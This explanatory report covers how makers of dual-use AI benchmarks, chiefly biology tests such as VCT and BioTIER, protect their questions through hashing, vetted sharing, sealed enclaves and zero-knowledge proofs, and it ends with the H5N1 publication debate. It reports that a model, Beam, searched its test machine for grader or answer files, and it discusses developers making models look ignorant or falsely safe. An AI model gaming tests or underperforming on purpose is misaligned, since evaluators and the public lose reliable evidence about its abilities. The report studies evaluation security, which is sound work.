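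1. The organisers publish the problems.
2. A developer's model solves them, and the developer keeps the solutions private.
3. The developer turns each solution into a proof that it satisfies the problem, and submits the proof.
4. Anyone can verify the proof and count the problem as solved.

Zhao and colleagues tried this on two kinds of problem. One was Boolean satisfiability, which means finding a set of true-or-false choices that meets a list of conditions. For example, a host might have to invite Ann or Bob, invite Carol, and not invite Bob and Carol together. The solution is to invite Ann and Carol. With hundreds of guests and thousands of conditions, a solution can be very hard to find but is still quick to check.

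The discrete logarithm problem asks for a missing exponent. For example, which power of 3 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17? The answer is the fourth, since 3⁴ is 81, which is 13 more than 68. In symbols, the solver knows g, h and p and must find x:

gˣ mod p = h

Checking a proposed x takes one short calculation, while finding it becomes impractical when the numbers are hundreds of digits long and well chosen.

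Both problems suit the method because the problem itself determines whether an answer is right. The organisers don't need an answer key, and the check is a fixed calculation they can build into the proof system. They can also make the set of possible answers as large as they like, which defeats blind guessing. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) uses the same feature differently. Its program generates new logic puzzles on demand and proves that each has exactly one solution, so there is no fixed set of questions to keep secret.

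Factual knowledge has no such built-in check. No calculation can establish who first built a piano with a fourth pedal, so a proof has to refer to an answer that somebody has already recorded. The two proposals could be combined. The experts would publish a hashmark, and the developer would prove that it knows a text that gives the published code when hashed with the question. This would show that the developer had the right answer without revealing it to anyone who didn't already know it.

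Cryptographers already know how to prove statements of this form, but the combination would have two serious problems. First, the proof has to cover every step of the hash calculation, so producing one for a hash designed to be slow and memory-intensive would take an enormous amount of computation. A faster hash would reduce that computation but also make guessing faster. Second, the zero-knowledge proof protects only the developer's submission, so anyone could still run guesses against the published hash.

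P4Bench's proofs are also poorly suited to dual-use testing because they guard against developers claiming solutions they don't have. That protection matters in mathematics, where developers want high scores. A developer worried about regulation may prefer its model to look ignorant, and it can simply submit no proofs, since a missing proof doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

A correct answer also doesn't show that the model found it, since a person or ordinary software could have. Bricman hoped that zero-knowledge proofs would one day cover the entire test, including the model's calculations. That would involve much more computation. *NanoZK* (2026) puts a single pass through GPT-2, a small model from 2019, at more than 100 million multiplications.

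### What became of the proposal

No hashmark on a sensitive subject appears to have been released publicly for outsiders to try to crack. When the paper came out, Straumli AI, Bricman's company, planned to circulate a few trial versions within weeks, and it later described the method as already in use. Without a public test, the case for the protocol's security rests on argument and on experience with passwords, and nobody has measured how many answers a determined group with a good model could recover.

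Straumli's next known project was a different kind of test, a benchmark of how well AI agents carry out cyberattacks. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, recommended $400,000 for Bricman to lead its development. The grant description doesn't mention hashing.

Tests of this kind are often capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model breaks into a practice computer and retrieves a string of characters that the test maker has hidden there. The string is ideal for hashing because the test maker can choose a long random one that nobody could guess. But the string is worthless to an attacker. The useful knowledge is the method of breaking in, and hashing the string does not protect a written solution that explains that method.

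## Keeping the questions private and sharing them with vetted parties

Neither screening nor hashing works well for questions about practical laboratory skill. Screening removes the questions closest to dangerous knowledge, and hashing protects only short answers that are hard to guess. Many test makers therefore publish the scores but show the questions only to parties they approve, usually AI developers and established research groups.

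### Why the most useful questions are the hardest to publish

A question helps compare models only if some of them get it wrong, and leading models now answer most textbook questions correctly. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative. Models have recently improved mainly on difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks.

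Makers of private tests look for difficult questions whose answers can't easily be found by searching the web. SecureBio, the non-profit that hands out WMDP's restricted reading list, wanted the questions in its virology test to be "Google-proof" in this way. Publishing the answers might put some of them on the web for the first time. Readers would learn more from them than from the answers to a textbook quiz, and future models could pick them up in training.

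Suppose a test-taker is told that a piano string goes flat within an hour of tuning, sees a photograph of how the wire winds around its pin, and has to choose which of five explanations fit. An experienced tuner might recognise the fault from having seen it before, while a beginner could search for days without finding a matching description. A few hundred such cases with answers would give the beginner part of what an apprenticeship provides.

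### How SecureBio built its virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and CAIS released in April 2025, consists of questions about what went wrong in a laboratory experiment or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Each had at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was nearly six. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, with neither side knowing who the other was. The developers also dropped any question that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

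SecureBio left out a small part of virology that it judged too hazardous even for a private test. It also left out general methods of molecular and cell biology, so the questions cover virology techniques with dual-use potential and closely related techniques.

According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a new model that anyone can download, each question lists four to ten statements. To get a question right, the model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Five statements allow 32 possible selections, so a random guess succeeds about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on WMDP. Someone who judges each statement correctly 75% of the time would get all five right about 24% of the time (0.75⁵), if the mistakes are independent.

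This helps explain why the experts averaged only 22.1%, even in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test. It beat 94% of the virologists when both answered the same questions.

The format also rules out hashing because ten statements allow only 1,024 selections. At Bricman's rate of a minute per guess, an attacker could try them all in about 17 hours.

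SecureBio points out that each reference answer is a consensus among a few virologists. The team was surprised by how often individual experts missed that consensus and how often the models matched it. It attributes this to the models having absorbed the views of many specialists from papers, patents and online forums. The team also noticed a few questions on which models consistently gave a different answer from the key. If the test were public, any virologist could check those questions and say which answer was right.

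### Two versions and the current scores

Reports from 2026 give different sizes for the test because SecureBio has replaced it with a new version. The original had 322 questions. Reflection AI used the new version, called VCT-V2 and dated 24 July 2026, which has 279. Reflection AI gives no reason for the lower number. Questions with images fell from 221 to 172, while text-only questions rose from 101 to 107, so at least six of the text-only questions must be new or rewritten from questions that used to have an image.

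Scores have risen a good deal since o3. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the original 322 questions when SecureBio tested it in April 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* lists a score of about 54% for that model, which came out in June. None of the human experts scored that high.

Models that anyone can download now reach similar levels. Reflection AI tested models on only the new version's 107 text-only questions, on which experts averaged 21.1%. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, and Reflection AI's own model, Beam, scored 52%. These scores are not directly comparable with the OpenAI scores because the questions differ.

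### Who has the questions

VCT circulates mainly among AI developers. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5, quoted in TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, describes the test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", an industry body that leading AI companies set up to work on safety. The Forum also supported VCT's development through its work with the AI Safety Fund, a grant programme, according to its *Latest from the FMF*.

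Developers' copies evidently include the answers, since Reflection AI scored its own model. Reflection AI also says that the shared release of World-Class Biology, another SecureBio test, includes a reference explanation and a marking rubric for every question. Each approved company therefore holds the kind of material that a private benchmark is meant to keep from spreading.

Developers want these tests partly because their safety policies depend on them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of deploying a model only if it answers fewer than one in twenty restricted queries on an internal benchmark the company developed with SecureBio.

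### Four release policies from 2026

Four more biology benchmarks appeared in June and July 2026, each with a different compromise between openness and secrecy. One, like VCT, measures what a model can do. The other three mainly measure whether a model refuses requests that it should refuse.

In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) test whether AI agents can use software tools to complete three multi-step biology tasks, including writing a program for a laboratory robot. They withhold the prompt for the most sensitive task, which involves getting around a security check. They acknowledge that publishing the rest still creates an attention hazard but judge that the benefits of systematic safety testing outweigh it.

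One of the paper's reasons is that the tasks test abilities already documented in public literature. That is persuasive for two of the tasks, but according to the results section, the third has no published protocol. Withholding the third task's prompt is therefore sensible, although the paper still explains the task's aim and scoring.

BioTIER, also from SecureBio, has 542 prompts. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) recommends that models refuse 398 of them when the general public asks and answer the other 144, which are harmless. The 52 models tested correctly refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the 398. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* invites AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers to request the prompts, and a public tracker shows the results.

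The tracker is useful because refusal scores change quickly. When the team retested four models in July, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the 398 prompts, up from 45.5%, while GPT-5.5 refused 52.3%, down from 67.2%. Most of the models answered every prompt on one high-risk topic, which Marshall and colleagues keep secret by referring to it only by a code.

Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) restricted access to the full set of tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, which they call accepted practice in biosecurity research. The set has 61 tasks from legitimate published research and 46 fictional requests with a hazard concealed in the attached data, and they published one example of each kind. A model can refuse the second kind for the right reason only if it is skilled enough to find the hazard, so the benchmark partly measures capability.

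In *BioDisclose*, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) use a four-level scale, from a refusal to a complete procedure, to grade how much a model reveals. They plan to publish their 480 prompts, which come from 24 scenarios, as templates with placeholders for the sensitive details. A template for questions about pianos might read "Explain how to carry out [PROCEDURE] on [INSTRUMENT]". Readers could see how the test works and write similar prompts, but they wouldn't be able to repeat the original test exactly.

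| Benchmark | Makers and date | What it measures | What everyone can see | What the makers restrict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-Bench | Liu and colleagues, June 2026 | Capability | Descriptions of all three tasks, prompts for two, results | The prompt for the most sensitive task |
| BioSecBench-Refusal | Wintermute and colleagues, July 2026 | Refusal, and skill at spotting hidden hazards | 2 of 107 tasks, results | The other 105 tasks |
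| BioTIER | Marshall and colleagues, July 2026 | Refusal | Risk categories, results tracker | The full set of 542 prompts, available to approved developers and researchers |
| BioDisclose | Zhu and colleagues, July 2026 | Refusal, graded by how much the model reveals | Redacted templates, scoring guide, analysis code, results | Complete high-risk prompts and the most detailed model replies |

A capability test can accidentally measure a model's refusals instead of its knowledge. Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than 90% of the questions on a SecureBio test about human pathogens, which left too few answers to show what it knew. SecureBio therefore asks the developer for a version without safety filters or safety training when it tests a model before release.

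### SecureBio's rules for testing

In 2026, SecureBio published the rules it follows when it assesses a company's model. Several of them protect the questions.

It keeps a holdout set for its evaluations and regularly compares models' scores on these withheld tasks with their scores on the rest. A model that has trained on the shared questions should do noticeably better on those. If a model scores 70% on 100 shared questions and 50% on 50 equally difficult holdout questions, the 20-point gap is suspicious, because chance alone would typically produce a gap of about eight or nine points. A five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

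SecureBio also adds canary strings to its tests. These are unique sequences of characters that should appear nowhere else, so finding one on a public website shows that somebody has leaked the file. Developers can also search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. Neither check works if someone copies a question without the string.

When SecureBio runs a private test for a company, it doesn't share the solutions or the scoring details. The company could still record the questions, because they pass through its computers during the test. Without the solutions, the company would have to work out the answers before it could train on them, and a leak from the company would expose only the questions.

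This protection is missing when a developer runs the test itself, as Reflection AI did with VCT. Both the staff and the model may then have access to the answers. Reflection AI found that Beam, while working on ABC-Bench tasks, searched the test computer for files whose names suggested they contained graders or expected answers. Beam found nothing that helped.

SecureBio gives companies only overall scores so that they can't identify particular tasks and train a model to do better on them. Overall scores can still reveal answers if someone submits many slightly different sets of responses, but SecureBio runs the test and controls the number of attempts. The drawback is that developers don't get the question-by-question results they want.

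Companies are not allowed to train on any part of the tests. SecureBio can't observe their training directly, so it depends on contracts and on the holdout set to expose violations. It says its procedures would prevent harmful misuse even if a company broke its contract.

SecureBio applies similar rules to what it publishes. It leaves out hazardous findings, which it identifies using BioTIER's refusal prompts and advice from academics, civil society and governments. It also tells readers whether the omissions affect its conclusions. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable results. In its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio quoted some of the model's replies with bracketed descriptions in place of the sensitive parts.

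### Who decides who may see the questions

Test makers generally choose who receives their data. SecureBio offers BioTIER's data to organisations "with a track record in AI safety research", while Wintermute and colleagues give no criteria. AI developers can qualify easily, although they have the most to gain from a favourable score.

Several AI companies helped pay for BioTIER's development, and SecureBio sometimes charges companies for running an assessment. Marshall and colleagues say the funders had no role in writing the prompts or analysing the results. SecureBio refuses any funding that depends on what it finds, and discloses the funding it accepts. It also follows AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators, though it helped write that standard. These are reasonable safeguards against biased results, but they don't give anyone outside SecureBio a say in who receives its tests.

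Vetting applicants is also difficult. Marshall and colleagues discuss this problem for scientists who want access to less restricted AI models. People can share their login details or fake an affiliation, and confirming someone's identity doesn't reveal their intentions. The same problems arise with people who ask for a copy of a test.

### Researchers without connections

A doctoral student with a new idea for making models safer may have no track record and may struggle to build one without access to the tests. Even an approved applicant may not be able to use a private test as freely as unlearning researchers use WMDP.

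The makers offer outsiders results instead. SecureBio publishes all of its scores on a dashboard that covers models from nine companies over more than three years. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that publishing a single sample question preserves many of the benefits of privacy while giving outsiders valuable insight into a test. Scores and sample questions are enough for following trends, but not for checking an answer key or trying out a new defence.

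Access isn't limited to the largest companies. Reflection AI ran six of SecureBio's benchmarks on Beam, its first openly released model. But Beam has 501 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and a company that can afford to train a model that large is in a very different position from a student seeking access. The procedure that Zhu and colleagues propose may suit newcomers better. Applicants would state their research purpose, intended use, plan for handling the data and affiliation, but wouldn't need a track record.

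### What a leak would cost

Sharing the questions with more researchers makes a leak more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has a 1% chance per year of leaking a copy. With 20 recipients, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With 100 recipients, it is about 63%.

The harm from a leak depends on the test. SecureBio describes the techniques in VCT as standard methods that laboratories use every day for beneficial research. A leak would ruin the test and waste the work of 68 experts, but it wouldn't expose the most hazardous material, which VCT leaves out. Leaking the human pathogens test that Claude Opus 4 mostly refused would be worse, because biosecurity experts chose its pathogens for their potential use in weapons.

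Refusal tests contain requests without reference answers, but the requests alone can be misused. Someone who obtained BioTIER's prompts would have an expert-written list of dangerous things to ask a model with weak safeguards. Of the 52 models tested, the one that refused least often gave a substantive reply to 379 of the 398 prompts that it should have refused, although Marshall and colleagues did not check whether the replies were accurate. A developer could also use a leaked copy to train its model to refuse those particular prompts, which would make the model look safer than it is. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge this risk and have kept some prompts back to detect such training.

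Under Zhu and colleagues' plan, an approved researcher may receive only the part of the test that the project needs, so a leak from one recipient would not expose the rest.

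## Running the test where neither side sees the other's material

An evaluator such as SecureBio could stop a company from recording its test questions by running the company's model on the evaluator's own machines, but the company would first have to hand over the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Developers rarely agree to that. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that governments increasingly treat the theft of weights as a national security issue.

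Testing a model for dual-use knowledge has been called a mutual privacy problem, because each side needs something the other wants to keep private. Developers don't strictly need to see the evaluators' questions, but they want to confirm that evaluators are staying within agreed limits, and the monitoring this requires could expose the questions. Evaluators may also want to hide their methods so that developers can't game the test. Volkswagen, for example, cheated on US emissions tests with software that recognised the official test conditions from details such as speed and steering wheel position.

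At present, the evaluator usually takes the risk of exposing its questions to the developer. External testing is mostly voluntary, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse the test. Some developers promise not to keep records of certain customers' queries, but it isn't clear that an evaluator could verify this. The makers of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one.

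A neutral third party could hold both the model and the questions, but everyone would have to trust it. A sealed computer is meant to do the same job without anyone being able to look inside.

### How the sealed computer works

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a hardware-protected part of a computer that keeps code and data hidden from the machine's operator. The processor creates a key when the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. A cloud company employee who copied the memory would get only encrypted data.

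Encryption alone doesn't stop the software inside the enclave from sending the questions to someone, so the two sides rely on attestation, signed evidence of which code the enclave is running. As the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it, and changing any line of the software would change its hash. The processor signs the hashes with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer vouches for that key in a published certificate.

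An evaluator also has to know what the hashes should be. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) recommends using public source code that compiles to an identical program every time, so anyone can rebuild it and compare the hashes. The evaluator also sends the enclave a fresh random number to include in the signed report, so that a dishonest operator can't pass off an old report from a different run as the current one.

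Suppose the piano tuners want to give their private exam to a company's unreleased model. Under this design, which uses PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, the test would go as follows:

1. One side rents an enclave from a cloud company. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Each side requests the signed report and checks the hashes.
3. If necessary, each side shares a mock version of its material, such as three invented questions, so that the other can write compatible code.
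4. Each side uploads its real material and code through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
5. Each side reviews and approves the other's code.
6. The enclave runs the exam, sends the results to whoever the two sides have agreed on, and shuts down.

The fifth step is awkward because the code may contain trade secrets. The company can black out parts of its code if those parts call only functions from an approved list. The list might include matrix multiplication but no function that can send data over a network.

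| Material | What the developer sees | What the evaluator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Everything | Nothing |
| Questions and reference answers | Nothing | Everything |
| Developer's code for running the model | Everything | Everything except the blacked-out parts |
| Model's replies | Nothing, unless both sides agree | Everything or nothing, as agreed |
| Score | As agreed | As agreed |

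The protection also depends on what the two sides allow out of the enclave. The company can learn very little about the exam from a total of 61 out of 100, but it could work out much of what the tuners had asked from the model's full replies. The company also has to check that the tuners' scoring program can't send out pieces of the model disguised as results.

### From public stand-ins to a commercial model

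*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, built by researchers at Microsoft Research India. The system supports five arrangements. Three require the participants to trust the developer, the test's owner or a third party. The fourth uses an enclave. The fifth uses secure multi-party computation, in which each side's computer works on scrambled data and neither side learns the other's secrets.

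Rajore and colleagues compared enclaves with multi-party computation using public models and datasets. Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, took 0.0530 seconds per test item on an ordinary machine and 0.0535 seconds in an enclave, an increase of about 1%. For a much smaller language model, the increase was about 18%. Multi-party computation took 12.3 seconds per item with Llama2-7B, more than 200 times as long, and running the whole test of 5,153 items would have sent about 199 terabytes between the two machines. Multi-party computation removes the need to trust a chip manufacturer, but it is too slow and transfers too much data to be practical for large tests.

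Later in 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tried the procedure across two organisations. They used public stand-ins for their confidential material, with GPT-2 replacing an Anthropic model and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio replacing a government test. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation. The evaluator could also see the model's architecture, the internal design that companies often keep secret, which would be a problem for an unreleased model, though it wasn't for GPT-2.

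*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), from a Cambridge team, describes a way to connect a sealed test to the model the public later uses. The enclave publishes a signed record linking the model's hash, the test's hash and the score. The developer later serves the model from another enclave, which checks that the model's hash matches the record. Users can then confirm that the model answering them is the one that earned the score, which prevents a developer from testing one version and selling another.

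The team's prototype was slow because it ran on Amazon enclaves without graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run language models. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report that it cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as a GPU. But the second ratio matches their prices for a GPU and an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. They expect enclaves with GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, and TRUCE's measurements suggest it could be much lower.

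The model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, also had to be compressed because memory was limited. The compressed model scored 51.4% on the general-knowledge exam MMLU in the enclave, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on the GPU. A similar loss on a test of dangerous knowledge would make a model look safer than it is.

### The 2026 double-blind tests

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first sealed tests of a commercial company's secret model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which ran on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent body, tested it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry consortium MLCommons. These prompts came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts, designed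 to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the replies. AVERI's own staff decrypted and judged the replies to the AILuminate prompts. The main advance over the 2024 trial was that both sides now had something real to lose.

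The technical report gives an overhead of less than 5%, but that figure comes from NVIDIA. The team didn't publish its own measurement or any scores. Trask and colleagues consider the hardware less of an obstacle than the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

They also report where the pilot fell short of their design. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted that some of Google's code would run without AVERI being able to inspect it or restrict it to approved functions. Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get identical hashes, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation.

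The design is meant to protect an evaluator unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer conspire, but together these gaps weaken that guarantee considerably. In the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, supplied code that AVERI couldn't inspect and vouched for the attestation, so AVERI still had to trust the company whose model it was testing. There is no evidence that Google looked at the prompts, and doing so would have been harder than reading them in an ordinary log. Renting the enclave from a different cloud company and using an independent verifier would reduce AVERI's dependence on Google, but AVERI would still have to trust code it couldn't inspect.

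The largest models need many GPUs working together, and an observer might learn something from the timing of messages between the GPUs. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters of enclaves, but the pilot didn't test one.

### Proving which model ran

A developer can also use cryptography to prove that a particular model got a particular score, without relying on a chip manufacturer. It first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short code that fixes them without revealing them. It then runs the model and produces a zero-knowledge proof that those weights gave the answers. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on a range of models.

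Their method hides the weights but assumes that the test inputs are public. Bucknall and colleagues observe that this proposal and a similar one both let the developer see the whole audit. The developer needs the questions to run its model on them. Proofs of this kind would therefore suit WMDP, whose questions anyone can download, but would not keep the Virology Capabilities Test's questions secret from the developer.

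These proofs take a lot of computation because the prover has to account for every intermediate number in the model's calculation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a system called zkLLM that took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens.

Costs have since fallen sharply. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved 4,096 tokens from the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. Across Solberg's tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so the system is meant for models whose weights are already public. It also requires a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. That version's most likely next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time, so a proved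 score belongs to a slightly different model unless the developer also serves the whole-number version to customers.

Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. Solberg reports that it processes about 111 tokens a second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. By default, each proof covers one output token following a 1,024-token passage. That is enough for a multiple-choice test, where the answer is one letter. If each of WMDP's 3,668 questions filled one passage, proving every answer would take a little over nine hours.

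The extra computation is no longer a decisive objection when the test is published. An enclave is more practical for a private test because it adds far less computation and can hide both the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator.

### What the hardware can't guarantee

Attestation is only as reliable as the chip that signs the report. If the secret numbers in the chip leak, an attacker could forge a report from a machine that isn't sealed. Schnabl and colleagues cite several successful attacks on enclaves, including one that gives the processor false information about where data sits in memory. Manufacturers can fix a flaw, and evaluators can refuse reports from machines without the fix, but neither step recovers questions that someone has already copied.

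Running the test on enclaves from several manufacturers makes the score more trustworthy, since an attacker would have to break every enclave to fake it consistently. But it also makes the questions easier to steal, because an attacker needs to break only one. A test maker worried mainly about spreading dangerous knowledge should probably use a single, carefully chosen system.

An enclave also can't fix a bad test. If the answer key is wrong, the enclave will still score the model against it, and the public can't read the questions to find the mistake. Rajore and colleagues suggest letting an auditor inspect a random sample of the questions. If 5% of the questions were faulty, the chance that a random 100 would all be sound is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The owner first publishes a commitment to the questions, and the enclave checks that it has received the same ones, which stops the owner from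 showing the auditor one test and running another. The auditor still has to read 100 questions, so the owner of a test on a dangerous subject has to trust one more person with them.

The evaluator also can't tell from a hash whether the developer has supplied a version without safety training. SecureBio asks for such a version so that refusals don't hide what a model knows. Developers are reluctant to share one, but an enclave could make them more willing, because the evaluator could receive a score without being able to use the model freely.

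### Sealed tests of dangerous knowledge

No published sealed run appears to have used a benchmark of dangerous knowledge. AVERI's test came closest, since its prompts included requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, along with prompts about cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. But AILuminate measures whether replies break its safety rules, so a model that knew a great deal and refused every request would score very well. The five biology rows in the 2024 trial came from a public dataset, and the other experiments used standard public benchmarks.

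Google DeepMind's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says the method will become particularly important for more sensitive uses, such as cybersecurity tests and tests run by governments.

The Virology Capabilities Test would be a good candidate, because a simple program inside the enclave could mark the model's selections and release only the total score. Tests with written answers are harder to run this way. Either a second model has to mark the answers inside the enclave, or people have to read them outside, as AVERI's staff did. Some of those answers could contain the information the test is meant to protect. Tests that let a model search the web are harder still, because its search terms would carry parts of the questions out of the enclave.

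## How much a published benchmark would teach a reader

Hidden answers, vetting and sealed computers all make a test slower to run or harder to check. These precautions are worth the trouble only if a published test would teach readers something they couldn't easily learn elsewhere, and researchers disagree about whether it would.

One argument for publishing is that the facts are already available. The ABC-Bench team relied on this argument when it released most of its biology tasks, and anyone can now ask a chatbot similar questions. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues reason similarly about AI models, arguing that evaluators should consider how much risk a model adds beyond older tools such as search engines. They also warn that attempts to restrict scientific information, especially in biology, face serious practical and legal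 difficulties.

The counterargument is that experts have already selected, checked and assembled the facts in a benchmark. Lewis and colleagues measure hazard against what is already widely available, as the other side does, but they point out that information can substitute for other resources. A checked answer sheet might therefore help a beginner who has no teacher and little money.

A published test could add to the danger through its answers, its questions, or its use as training material for a model. The evidence differs for each.

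### What readers could learn from the answers

The closest evidence comes from uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested novices on biology problems they could solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts who had used only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

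Physical laboratory work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 participants. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), access to a model did not significantly improve the novices' ability to complete the tasks, although they made modest gains on intermediate steps. The group with a model finished the cell-culture task sooner on average but was no faster at molecular cloning. A trial of this size can't rule out a modest benefit, and current models are considerably more capable than those of mid-2025. The review also cites a later analysis whose authors think researchers overstate how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is.

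Experts have checked the answer sheet, but it can't explain a step or respond to a mistake as a model can. Published answers would therefore probably help most with work on paper or on a computer, and a complete novice would still struggle in the laboratory. People with some training may be a greater concern. Chan and colleagues suggest that users with basic university-level biology may gain more from a model than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. They would also be better able to use an answer sheet.

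### The H5N1 papers

Governments have argued before about whether published details would help an attacker. In autumn 2011, two teams wanted to publish experiments in which they had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin his to *Nature*.

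US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. According to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the board could only give advice because it had no legal authority over publication. In December it advised the journals to leave out the details someone would need to repeat the experiments. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board wanted health officials to learn that H5N1 could become a pandemic threat, without giving anyone instructions for making it one.

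In February 2012, after a meeting at the World Health Organization, 22 scientists and officials from 11 countries called for the papers to appear in full. Kawaoka and Fouchier revised their manuscripts, and the board met again in March. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The mutations in the revised papers did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The data could also help countries watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and withholding them might damage international cooperation on flu. Collins announced in April that the government agreed (*Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, 2012). *Nature* published Kawaoka's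 paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

There was also a practical reason. Ken Berns, a board member, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that "they couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international channel for sending the missing details to people who needed them and no agency would take on the job.

The six dissenters still thought Fouchier's paper could directly help someone cause harm, and they doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of the data. Michael Osterholm, a flu expert at the University of Minnesota, complained in a letter that the information presented in March was "one-sided", according to CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study*. For example, the board heard that the findings mattered for surveillance but received no briefing on how well surveillance worked.

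These papers reported new discoveries, while a benchmark mostly collects what some experts already know. Health agencies around the world might have needed the flu data, but fewer people need a benchmark's answer key, and most of them are easier to identify. Test makers such as SecureBio already have the kind of controlled channel that the board lacked, so the practical argument for publishing everything is weaker for benchmarks.

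In the vote on Fouchier's paper, six of the eighteen advisers disagreed with the rest about the danger, though all had heard the same presentations. Under WMDP's first-round screening rule, one expert's objection would have been enough to keep the paper unpublished.

### The al-Qaeda message

The best-known evidence that merely pointing to a danger can cause harm is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, sent to its military chief in April 1999. A journalist found it on a computer he had bought in Kabul, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes it at length. Zawahiri wrote that his group had noticed biological weapons only because "the enemy drew our attention to them" by often worrying in public about how easy they were to make. The two men started a small weapons programme the following month.

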